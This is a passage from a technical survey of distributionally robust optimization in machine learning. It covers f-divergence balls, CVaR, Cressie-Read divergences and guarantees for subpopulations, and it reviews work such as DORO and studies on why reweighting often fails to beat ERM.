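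Theorem 3 of Sinha and colleagues gives an upper bound for a chosen penalty. Birrell and Shen deal with the ball itself, so their proof has to cover every penalty. They show that if movement is free up to a distance $\delta$ and each further unit costs at least $b$, raising the penalty beyond $L/b$ changes nothing, because moving a point farther than $\delta$ is then penalized by more than it could add to the loss. The proof therefore needs a fine grid only for lower penalties. $D_n$ depends on the grid's size only through a logarithm, so even a large $L$ increases it little. The theorem covers soft-ball costs like those of Bui and colleagues, and a second version covers sets that also reweight the data.

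Birrell and Shen conclude from this kind of analysis that robust training needs little more data than ordinary training. But such bounds are already far too loose for neural networks. The covering number at precision $uM$ typically grows like $u^{-d}$ for a model with $d$ parameters. At that rate, with a million parameters and 50,000 training images, $2D_n$ is about 95 times $M$, even though the two worst-case losses can't differ by more than $M$. Reducing $2D_n$ to a tenth of $M$ would take about 45 billion images.

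A companion theorem shows that a model trained on the sample is nearly optimal for the population if its worst-case loss on the sample is close to the lowest that any parameters achieve. Nobody can check this condition for a deep network, since that requires solving both the inner and outer problems almost exactly.

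## Subpopulations as reweightings of the training distribution

In the earlier accent shift, a group that makes up 2% of the training speakers makes up all of the test speakers. A Wasserstein ball of useful size does not cover this shift. Covering such shifts requires a set of distributions that reweight the training data.

### Density ratios and f-divergence balls

Let $P$ be a shifted distribution that gives no probability to anything that never occurs under $P_0$. The density ratio $L(z) = \frac{dP}{dP_0}(z)$ is the factor by which the shift multiplies the probability of $z$. It is never negative, and its average under $P_0$ is 1. In the accent example, $L$ is 50 for speakers with the accent and 0 for everyone else. The expected loss after the shift is a weighted average of the old losses:

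$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L(Z)\,\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

For a fixed model, this expression is linear in $L$ and depends on the model only through its loss on each example. A developer with a finite dataset can therefore find the worst weights exactly, even for a neural network, whereas a search for the worst pixel perturbation is not guaranteed to find it.

An f-divergence measures how far $L$ strays from 1:

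$$D_f(P\|P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[f(L(Z))],$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$. The function $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the χ² divergence. An f-divergence ball contains every $P$ whose divergence from $P_0$ is at most a chosen radius.

Hashimoto and colleagues define the χ² divergence with the function $(t-1)^2$, while Duchi and Namkoong use half of that. Below, $r$ is a radius on the first scale and $\rho$ is a radius on the second, so $r = 2\rho$ for the same ball.

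### Every subpopulation above a minimum size

A divergence of 4 or 50 means little to most people, whereas a minimum group size is easy to discuss. Consider all the subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population. These are the distributions $P$ for which

$$P_0 = \beta P + (1-\beta)Q \quad\text{for some } \beta \ge \alpha \text{ and some distribution } Q.$$

Here $\beta$ is the subpopulation's share and $Q$ is the distribution of everyone else. Duchi and Namkoong note that this set consists of exactly the distributions whose density ratio is at most $1/\alpha$.

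To prove this, first suppose that $P_0 = \beta P + (1-\beta)Q$. Then $P_0$ is at least $\beta P$ everywhere, so $L \le 1/\beta \le 1/\alpha$. Conversely, suppose that $L \le 1/\alpha$ for some $\alpha < 1$, and define $Q = (P_0 - \alpha P)/(1-\alpha)$. The bound on $L$ makes $Q$ nonnegative everywhere, its total probability is 1, and $P_0 = \alpha P + (1-\alpha)Q$.

We can also construct the group directly by drawing examples $z$ from $P_0$ and admitting each with probability $\alpha L(z)$, which the cap keeps at or below 1. The admitted examples make up a share $\alpha$ of the population and have distribution $P$. They need not share an accent, an age or any other trait that a person could name. The examples that a model gets wrong are also a subpopulation if there are enough of them.

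In a dataset of $n$ examples, each example starts with weight $1/n$, and the cap lets the adversary raise it to at most $1/(\alpha n)$. To maximize the weighted loss, the adversary gives the maximum weight to the example with the highest loss, then to the next highest, and so on until the weights add up to 1. The weighted loss is then the average loss on the worst $\alpha$ fraction of the data, which is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$.

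Take ten examples, seven with a loss of 0.1 and the others with losses of 0.5, 1 and 2. The mean loss is 0.42. At $\alpha = 0.2$, no example can have a weight above 0.5, so the adversary splits the weight equally between the two examples with the highest loss, and the CVaR is 1.5. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the maximum weight is 0.4. The adversary assigns 0.4 to each of those two examples and the remaining 0.2 to the third worst, which gives $0.4\cdot2 + 0.4\cdot1 + 0.2\cdot0.5 = 1.3$.

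The same value comes from a minimization over a single number:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[(\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}, \qquad (u)_+ = \max(u,0).$$

To see why, pick any $\eta$. For every $P$ in the set,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \le \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+] \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[(\ell-\eta)_+],$$

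where the second step uses the cap on the density ratio. Every $\eta$ therefore gives an upper bound. The bound is exact when $\eta$ is the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of the losses, because the worst distribution gives the maximum weight to everything above that quantile and no weight to anything below it. In the example with $\alpha = 0.25$, the quantile is 0.5, and the formula gives $0.5 + (0.5 + 1.5)/2.5 = 1.3$. Other thresholds do worse, with 1.38 at $\eta = 0.1$ and 1.4 at $\eta = 1$.

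### The Cressie-Read family

CVaR limits the largest density ratio. Duchi and Namkoong also study softer limits, using a family of divergences that the statisticians Cressie and Read introduced in 1984. For $k > 1$,

$$f_k(t) = \frac{t^k - kt + k - 1}{k(k-1)}.$$

At $k = 2$ this is half the χ² function, and as $k$ approaches 1 it becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Because $L$ has mean 1, a ball of radius $\rho$ amounts to a limit on a moment of the density ratio, as *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) points out:

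$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L^k] \le 1 + k(k-1)\rho.$$

Such a limit allows very high density ratios on a small enough part of the population. A lower $k$ penalizes high ratios less, so at the same radius the ball is larger and the worst case is more severe.

With $k_* = k/(k-1)$ and $c_k = (1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$, the worst-case loss over the ball is

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta + c_k\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[(\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*}\Big\}.$$

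The proof that this is an upper bound is the same as for CVaR, except that Hölder's inequality replaces the cap. Only losses above the threshold $\eta$ contribute to the average in the formula, so Duchi and Namkoong describe protection against these shifts as controlling the tail of the loss distribution. For χ² balls, $k_* = 2$, so a loss that exceeds the threshold by 2 adds four times as much to that average as one that exceeds it by 1.

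### The radius that covers a group of known size

Hashimoto and colleagues connected χ² balls to minority groups. Their Proposition 2 states that if a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, its expected loss is at most the worst-case loss over the χ² ball of radius $r = (1/\alpha - 1)^2$. The proof bounds the distance between $L$ and 1 by $1/\alpha - 1$ everywhere. For a small group this is wasteful, because $L$ can be that large only on a small part of the population. Since $L \le 1/\alpha$ and $L$ has mean 1,

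$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[(L-1)^2] = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L^2] - 1 \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L] - 1 = \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

A radius of 4 is therefore enough at $\alpha = 0.2$, instead of 16, and a radius of 49 is enough at $\alpha = 0.02$, instead of 2,401. No smaller radius covers every group of that size, because if a group has no examples in common with the rest of the population, $L$ is $1/\alpha$ inside it and 0 outside, and the divergence is exactly $1/\alpha - 1$.

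Such a group also shows that Proposition 2 fails for groups larger than half the population. For them, $1/\alpha - 1$ is less than 1, but $|L - 1|$ equals 1 outside the group. This error is harmless in practice because developers set the radius by the smallest group. With at least two groups, the smallest contains at most half the population, and its radius also covers the larger groups.

In the example with ten losses and $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst-case average loss over subpopulations is 1.5. It rises to 1.61 over the χ² ball of radius 4, because the ball contains all those subpopulations and some other reweightings. It reaches 2, the largest loss in the data, over the ball of radius 16. That ball contains every reweighting of the ten points, since none has a χ² divergence above 9.

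The dual formula in Hashimoto and colleagues' paper is looser still. It uses the constant $\sqrt{1 + 2(1/\alpha-1)^2}$, which is correct for the halved scale, but the paper's own definition of χ² gives $\sqrt{1+(1/\alpha-1)^2}$. At $\alpha = 0.2$ these constants are 5.74 and 4.12, and the smaller radius gives $1/\sqrt{\alpha} = 2.24$. All three constants give valid upper bounds on the group's loss.

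The argument extends to every $k$. The cap implies $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L^k] \le \alpha^{-(k-1)}$, so the smallest Cressie-Read ball that covers all groups of size $\alpha$ has $c_k = \alpha^{-1/k_*}$. As $k$ goes to infinity, $k_*$ goes to 1 and the dual formula becomes that of CVaR.

### Serving hidden groups

In the earlier toy population, 90% of users are at −1 and 10% are at +1. Minimizing CVaR gives $\theta = -0.8$ (the ERM solution) at $\alpha = 1$, $\theta = -0.5$ at $\alpha = 0.4$, and $\theta = 0$ at any $\alpha$ up to 0.2. At $\theta = 0$ both groups have the same loss, although the objective uses no group labels.

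Duchi and Namkoong prove similar results for two kinds of mixture. In the first, each group's data scatter around its own centre with the same Gaussian noise. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the minimizer of CVaR approaches the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the group centres. The same point minimizes the largest group loss when the groups are known. In the second, each group follows its own linear regression, and there may be infinitely many groups. As $\alpha$ goes from 1 towards 0, the minimizer moves from the least-squares solution to the one that is best for the worst group. Both limits assume unlimited data. In a sample of $n$ examples, CVaR depends only on the example with the largest loss once $\alpha$ falls below $1/n$.

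They also simulated a change in the labelling rule by training linear classifiers on 100 points labelled by which side of a plane they fell on, with a tenth of the labels flipped at random, and then rotating the plane in the test data. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the robust model with $k = 1.5$ had the lowest after large rotations. Because of the flipped labels, every combination of input and label can occur in training, so any rotation is a reweighting with a density ratio of at most $0.9/0.1 = 9$. All the robust models used $\rho = 0.5$. The ball of that radius contains rotations of up to about 39 degrees for $k = 1.5$ and 25 degrees for $k = 2$, but less than 2 degrees for $k = 4$, so the robustness guarantee does not cover the advantage at larger angles.

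On real data, Duchi and Namkoong trained a linear classifier to recognize digits from neural network features. They replaced up to 10% of the handwritten training digits with typewritten ones and tested on typewritten digits. The table gives error rates in percent for ERM and for DRO with $k = 2$ and $\rho = 50$.

| Typewritten share of training data | All digits, ERM | All digits, DRO | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, DRO |
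|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 |
| 0.17% | 11.05 | 9.48 | 19.00 | 10.83 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 |

DRO lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Its benefit for typewritten digits varied by digit, and with no typewritten examples in training, it raised the error on the digit 6 from 35.63% to 38.39%. On the halved scale, $\rho = 50$ corresponds to $r = 100$, which covers every group that makes up at least 1/101 of the data. The guarantee therefore applies when typewritten digits make up 1% or more of the training set, and the improvements at lower shares are only empirical.

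In a regression task, Duchi and Namkoong predicted violent crime rates in 2,118 communities from 122 attributes. Over 50 random splits of the data, the robust models had median errors similar to or slightly higher than those of standard regularized regressions, but their largest errors were much smaller. Raising $\rho$ from 0.001 to 10 gradually increased the median error and reduced the maximum.

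Duchi and Namkoong then trained one classifier for each of 120 dog breeds, with 100 training images per breed, and counted a prediction as correct if the true breed was among the top five guesses. Accuracy on each model's hardest breed rose from 3% with ERM to 17% with DRO. Overall accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%, although DRO does not aim to improve it. They suspect that DRO acted partly as a regularizer, so the experiment is weak evidence that DRO helps hard groups in particular. Each classifier also had to separate 100 images of one breed from 11,900 others, and the reweighting may have helped by correcting that imbalance.

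CVaR can raise accuracy on a minority group considerably and still leave it low. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports average accuracy and accuracy on the worst of 16 combinations of identity and label in CivilComments, a benchmark for detecting toxic online comments. ERM reached 89.1% on average and 2.2% on the worst combination. CVaR reached 83.5% and 23.0%, while a method that used group labels reached 51.6% on the worst combination.

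### Feedback from users who leave

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to protect small groups partly because of the feedback loop in which badly served users leave and retraining then favours those who remain. Their population is a mixture of groups whose number, sizes and members are unknown. Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and $R_k$ the group's expected loss. A fraction $\nu(R_k)$ of them stays, where $\nu$ is a decreasing function, and $b_k$ new users join:

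$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k.$$

One of their examples has users at −1 and +1 with squared loss, equal numbers of new users in each group, and $\nu(R) = e^{-R}$. Suppose a small random fluctuation leaves the shares at $(1-d)/2$ and $(1+d)/2$. ERM moves the model to $\theta = d$, which gives the larger group a loss of $(1-d)^2$ and the smaller one a loss of $(1+d)^2$, so the larger group also keeps a higher fraction of its users. To first order, the imbalance in the next round is $3d/e \approx 1.10d$, which means it grows by about 10% per round. A model that stays at $\theta = 0$ retains the same fraction of both groups, and the imbalance falls to $d/e$, about 37% of its former size. Minimizing CVaR with any $\alpha \le 1-d$ keeps the model at $\theta = 0$.

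More generally, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that every group's share of users stays above a minimum $\alpha_{\min}$ if its shares of existing and new users both start above that minimum and the DRO loss is low enough in every round. They acknowledge that the loss condition is hard to verify in practice. In their classification simulation, the minority's accuracy under ERM collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, whereas DRO kept accuracy at about 80%.

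They also tested an autocomplete system with people. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, using ERM or DRO and five different proportions of African-American English and Standard American English. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk retyped ten tweets from one of the two dialects with the help of a model's suggestions. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using such a system. The study had 1,000 responses.

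Hashimoto and colleagues fitted curves to the responses and simulated how the user population would evolve. DRO raised median satisfaction among users typing African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and their retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decrease for the other group. The minority group ended up more satisfied than the majority. Comments from the workers suggest they valued help with slang more than with common words, so the training loss did not quite measure what users wanted.

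The survey supports the link between better suggestions and willingness to stay, but nobody actually left. The researchers also assigned the dialects, so the workers did not necessarily speak them.

Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that repeated DRO converges to a stable model if the population reacts weakly enough to each new version. They compared it with repeated ERM on synthetic data in which people adjust their attributes to the current classifier and no linear classifier can serve both groups well. With the weakest reaction, ERM settled at 89.3% accuracy for the majority and 54.0% for the minority, which made up 20% of the population. DRO settled at 68.7% and 67.0%, so the majority lost more accuracy than the minority gained, and overall accuracy fell from 83.4% to 68.4%.

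The argument from retention also assumes that groups with similar losses are equally likely to stay. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) disputes this for platforms that match users with each other. Retention behaviour on these platforms varies widely between individuals, so fairness is at best a rough proxy for retention, and the paper recommends optimizing retention directly.

### The cost in data

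Tail losses are harder to estimate than averages because they depend on rare events. Suppose the loss is $M$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. For small $p$, an adversary with a χ² ball of radius $r$ can raise this probability to $p + \sqrt{rp(1-p)}$. With $r = 4$ and $p = 1/10{,}000$, the raised probability is about 2%. But a sample of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no loss of $M$, in which case the estimated worst-case loss is 0.

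Duchi and Namkoong prove that a model trained on $n$ examples comes within about $n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}$ of the lowest possible worst-case loss, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and that no method has a better rate in $n$ for every distribution. For $k \ge 2$ this is the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes 4 times as much data. It takes 8 times as much for $k = 1.5$ and 2,048 times as much for $k = 1.1$. These rates are for the least favourable distributions. For a fixed distribution that satisfies certain smoothness conditions, the estimated parameters converge at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for any $k > 1$.

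*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) gives sharper results for the 0–1 loss, covering any set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension $d$, a standard measure of richness. Duchi and Namkoong's bounds need not apply to such sets, because those bounds depend on covering numbers that can be infinite. If some classifier in the set makes no errors, ordinary learning needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, while learning with a χ² ball of fixed radius needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$.

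If no classifier is perfect, both need about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The previous upper bound for χ² balls was $d/\varepsilon^4$. The new bounds also approach the ordinary ones as $\rho$ goes to 0, whereas the constant in Duchi and Namkoong's bound grows without limit.

### Training on small batches

The worst weights depend on how an example's loss compares with all the others, so we cannot determine them from a small batch. If we draw batches of five at random, with replacement, from the ten losses above, the CVaR of a batch at $\alpha = 0.2$ is its largest loss. This averages 1.18, well below the true CVaR of 1.5.

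In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove that this shortfall is at most of order $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ for batches of size $n$ and losses between 0 and $B$. For convex losses, they can then train to accuracy $\varepsilon$ with about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ gradient evaluations, however large the dataset or the model. When they trained linear models on digits and on ImageNet, they needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than methods that process the whole dataset at each step. In these experiments, the shortfall was negligible even with batches of ten.

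The dual formula avoids the shortfall because its expectation is an ordinary average. A developer can minimize it over $\theta$ and $\eta$ together. However, only examples with loss above $\eta$ contribute to the gradient for $\theta$, each multiplied by $1/\alpha$, so the gradient is noisy when $\alpha$ is small. For χ² balls, Hashimoto and colleagues fix $\eta$, minimize the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$, and search over values of $\eta$.

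Later work applies these objectives to larger models. *PERO* (2026) includes CVaR among the objectives for fine-tuning foundation models that classify encrypted network traffic. It uses the opposite convention for CVaR levels, so 0.9 means the worst 10%. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) argues that most existing algorithms are still poorly suited to neural networks, since many come from convex optimization or have to store a weight for every example. It proposes an optimizer, ALSO, and warns that exact worst-case weights can make a model overfit outliers.

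### Choosing α or ρ

The developer has to choose $\alpha$, the smallest fraction of the data that a group can make up and still be covered by the guarantee. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest basing this choice on the application. A developer might promise good performance for any group that makes up at least 20% of the data, or base $\alpha$ on the size of a known group. For a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they wanted good performance for patients aged 50 or older of every race. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the data, so they set $\alpha = 0.05$. The guarantee then also covers every other group of at least that size.

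When there is no obvious size to choose, Li and colleagues start from the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which CVaR does not exceed it. In the ten-loss example, a limit of 1 gives $\alpha \approx 0.36$. Every subpopulation with at least 36% of the data then has an average loss of at most 1, but some smaller ones have a higher average loss.

For Cressie-Read balls, a developer has to choose both $k$ and $\rho$, and Duchi and Namkoong regard the lack of guidance on choosing them as the main limitation of their approach. They offer two rules of thumb. One is to sort the training data by the value to be predicted, cut it into five equal groups, hold out a fifth of each, and pick the $k$ and $\rho$ with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The other is to tune $k$ and $\rho$ on a small dataset from a group on which models are known to do worse than average. In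 a simulation, 100 examples from a moderately unusual group were enough to find values that also worked well for a much rarer one.

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) proposes comparing sets by their worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the worst-case loss rises as the set grows from size zero. For χ² and other smooth divergences, this sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses. If the set instead caps the density ratio at $1+\varepsilon$, which gives CVaR at a level just below 1, the sensitivity is the mean loss minus the smallest loss, or $0.42 - 0.1 = 0.32$ in the ten-loss example. At such levels, the worst-case reweighting moves weight from the lowest-loss examples to all the others rather than concentrating it on the highest-loss ones.

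A developer who wants mild robustness that focuses on the tail can minimize a weighted average of the mean loss and the CVaR at a fixed level. The sensitivity is then the gap between the CVaR and the mean loss, which is 1.08 at $\alpha = 0.2$. Gotoh and colleagues plot the average loss against the sensitivity for sets of different sizes, so that a developer can see how much the average loss rises with each further reduction in sensitivity.

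## What goes wrong when every subpopulation counts

CVaR at level $\alpha$ protects every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, including groups that have nothing in common except that the current model does badly on them. Such a group may consist of mislabelled examples, or of people whose outcomes nobody could have predicted. Training on these groups can make a model worse for the minorities the method was meant to help.

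### Mislabelled and corrupted examples

A wrong label usually causes a high loss, and DRO gives the most weight to high losses. If 1% of labels are wrong and $\alpha = 0.05$, the mislabelled examples can receive up to 20% of the weight.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect in *DORO* on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether convicted people will reoffend. With 5,049 training examples, CVaR and χ² DRO were less accurate than ERM, both on average and on the worst demographic group. Their test accuracy jumped up and down during training, although their losses fell steadily. The researchers then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, DRO was accurate and stable. Flipping a fifth of the remaining labels at random barely affected ERM but made DRO inaccurate and unstable again.

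The label flipping gives cleaner evidence, because removing the fifth of the data with the highest losses also removes people who were recorded correctly but behaved unexpectedly.

DORO assumes that the training distribution is a mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\tilde{P}$, where $P$ is the clean distribution and $\tilde{P}$ can be any distribution. At each training step, the algorithm sorts the losses in a batch, sets aside the highest fraction $\varepsilon$, and minimizes the DRO loss on the rest. In the earlier example with ten losses and $\alpha = 0.2$, setting aside the top 10% removes the loss of 2 and lowers the CVaR from 1.5 to 0.78. A training example set aside at one step can return later.

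Zhai and colleagues prove that if the loss has a bounded fourth moment under $P$, the exact minimizer of the DORO objective has a CVaR on clean data within order $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ of the lowest possible. For χ² balls, the bound is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Cutting the noise to a sixteenth therefore cuts the first bound to an eighth but only halves the second. They also prove that no other method has better exponents in general.

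Another theorem bounds the loss of each group directly. If every group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the clean data and the mean squared loss is at most $\sigma^2$, each group's expected loss is at most

$$\max\Big\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon},\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\Big\},$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$ is the DORO loss on the contaminated data. However, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality already limits the group's loss to $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, however the model was trained. The theorem can improve on that only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $\alpha/9$, or 0.55% noise for a group with a 5% share.

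The table gives percent accuracy on the worst group. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The researchers defined four groups for COMPAS and 16 for each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | χ² DRO | χ² with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

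DORO raised worst-group accuracy in every case, but for χ² DRO on CelebA the gain was well within the margin of error. Worst-group accuracy also varied less from epoch to epoch. On CelebA, its standard deviation fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points for CVaR, still above ERM's 8.6.

DORO sets aside the examples with the highest loss, but these can come from a real minority rather than from outliers. A population with a 1% minority and a clean population with 1% contamination can produce the same data, so no algorithm can tell them apart without further information. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, and the experiments on CelebA typically set aside 0.5% to 1%, enough to exclude most or all of that group. Worst-group accuracy rose, which suggests that DORO didn't consistently exclude the group, but accuracy fell again when $\varepsilon$ was larger.

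Zhai and colleagues also used group labels to get these results, choosing $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$ and the final model by worst-group accuracy. They found no satisfactory way to choose a model without the labels. The best $\alpha$ for DORO on CelebA was 0.25, about 30 times the smallest group's share, so the group guarantee did not apply. Hashimoto and colleagues had asked whether an algorithm could protect unknown groups and resist outliers at once. DORO makes progress on this, but a developer who doesn't know the groups still has no reliable way to tune it.

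### Classification error

Even with clean labels, f-divergence DRO often yields the classifier that is best for the training distribution, as Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*

Their first theorem concerns the 0–1 loss. Let $R(\theta)$ be the ordinary error rate and $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)$ the worst-case error rate over an f-divergence ball. If $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_1) < 1$, then

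$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_1) < R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_2) \iff R(\theta_1) < R(\theta_2).$$

Under the 0–1 loss, examples differ only in whether the classifier gets them right. Because $f$ is convex, the adversary does best by weighting all errors equally, so the worst-case error depends only on the number of errors.

Suppose one classifier misclassifies every member of a 5% minority and nobody else, while another misclassifies 8% of every group. For a χ² ball of radius $r = 1$, the earlier formula $R + \sqrt{rR(1-R)}$ gives a worst-case error rate of 26.8% for the first and 35.1% for the second. DRO therefore selects the first classifier, even though it is wrong on the entire minority. A developer who chooses among models by worst-case error rate will likewise pick the one with the lowest ordinary error rate.

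In practice, developers train on a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy. The second theorem covers these losses when the classifier can be any function and the developer knows the training distribution exactly. DRO then has a solution that predicts the most probable label for each input, just as ERM does. To see why, suppose label A is more probable than label B at some input, but the classifier favours B. Label A has the higher loss, so the adversary multiplies A's probability by at least as much as B's. A therefore remains more probable under the worst-case distribution, so the classifier is not optimal against that distribution.

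With finite data and a limited model, DRO and ERM can differ. For models with a single real-valued output, the third theorem shows that every stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. The adversary weights each example by a nondecreasing function of its loss, so reweighting has the same effect on the gradient as changing the loss function.

Kullback-Leibler balls are an example. Let $m$ be the classifier's margin, which is positive for a correct prediction. The logistic loss is $\ell = \ln(1+e^{-m})$, with derivative $-e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$. The adversary's weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\gamma}$ for some $\gamma$ that depends on the radius. If $\gamma = 1$, the weights are proportional to $1+e^{-m}$, and the weighted derivative is proportional to $-e^{-m}$, the derivative of the exponential loss $e^{-m}$. The exponential loss is more sensitive to outliers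 than the logistic loss, but it is still a substitute for the error rate on the training distribution.

Regression does not have this problem if the developer uses the same loss for training and testing. The worst-case squared loss depends on how the errors are spread over the data, which is why DRO moved the model from −0.8 to 0 in the toy population. Classifiers with limited flexibility can also benefit. A steeper loss may shift a linear boundary towards rare, difficult examples, which is consistent with Duchi and Namkoong's gains on typewritten digits. But the theorems do not guarantee that this will reduce any group's error rate.

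Hu and colleagues propose letting the adversary change only the shares of categories that the developer specifies, such as class labels. For small χ² balls, the worst-case error rate is then the average error rate plus $\sqrt{r}$ times the standard deviation of the categories' error rates. If the categories are the minority and the majority, the first classifier above still has a worst-case error rate of 26.8%, but the second has a rate of only 8%, so the second now ranks better.

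They tested linear classifiers on eight datasets in twelve comparisons. Under the worst reweighting of categories, DRO over individual examples had a higher error rate than ERM in nine comparisons, while DRO over categories had a lower error rate than ERM in eleven. On Adult, a census dataset, DRO over categories reduced the worst-case error rate from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error rate from 15.3% to 18.7%. The tests used the same categories as training, so the results are weak evidence about shifts the developer did not anticipate.

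### Networks that fit every training example

A model with zero loss on every training example also has zero loss under every reweighting of those examples. Many models may fit the training data perfectly, and the DRO objective is zero for all of them. The starting point and the optimizer then determine which one training reaches.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the weights often don't affect even that choice. The results cover any method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, even if the weights change at every step. These methods include DRO over reweightings and group DRO, which minimizes the largest average loss among labelled groups.

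The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. Each example moves the parameters along its own input vector, and its weight affects only how far they move. Suppose the parameters start at zero, and the training set contains the input $(1,0,0)$ with target 1 and the input $(0,1,1)$ with target 2. Gradient descent can reach only parameters of the form $(a,b,b)$, and of these, only $(1,1,1)$ fits both examples. The parameters $(1,2,0)$ also fit, but gradient descent can't reach them with any choice of weights. More generally, if the input vectors are linearly independent, gradient descent ends at the same parameters under every weighting for which it drives the training loss to zero.

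A similar result holds for very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. As the width grows, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network shrinks to zero. The theorem requires each example's weight to converge to a positive value. CVaR may violate this condition because it gives many examples zero weight.

When a linear model can separate the classes, the logistic loss has no finite optimum, and the model's parameters grow without bound. Their direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin on the closest example, regardless of the weights, provided that each weight again converges to a positive value.

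Regularization can make the weights matter, but only if it is strong. For wide networks with squared loss, if the regularized model still reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from unregularized ERM's by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The theorems describe training that continues indefinitely, so they don't apply to early stopping. A loss that falls off polynomially as the margin grows also makes the limiting linear classifier depend on the weights. Developers can also go beyond reweighting, for instance by requiring larger margins on smaller groups or starting from a better pretrained model.

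The theorems may not describe practical networks well, because these networks are not infinitely wide and their internal features can change a lot during training. Still, empirical results are often disappointing. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) examined methods for protecting patient subpopulations and found that none, DRO included, consistently improved on ERM. Simpler changes, such as balanced sampling or choosing the model with the best worst-group performance, typically did better than DRO. Some groups were small, so the study could have missed modest differences.

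### Groups defined by inputs alone

The set of all subpopulations also lets the adversary select people by their outcomes. Suppose everybody in a dataset has the same record, and 10% reoffend. No model can do better than predicting a 10% risk for everyone, which gives an average logistic loss of 0.325. But the people who reoffend form a subpopulation with a loss of 2.30. The model that minimizes CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ instead predicts a 50% risk for everyone, which lowers the worst loss to 0.693 but is a much worse forecast.

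Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, avoid this by considering only groups defined by the input $X$. The relationship between inputs and labels then stays fixed, and the worst-case loss is the CVaR of the conditional risk $\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X]$, the expected loss at each input. In the example, the conditional risk is 0.325 for everyone, so the adversary cannot raise the loss above the average.

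This is easy to estimate if each input comes with many labels, for instance from several annotators. Usually there is only one. Duchi and colleagues therefore use the identity

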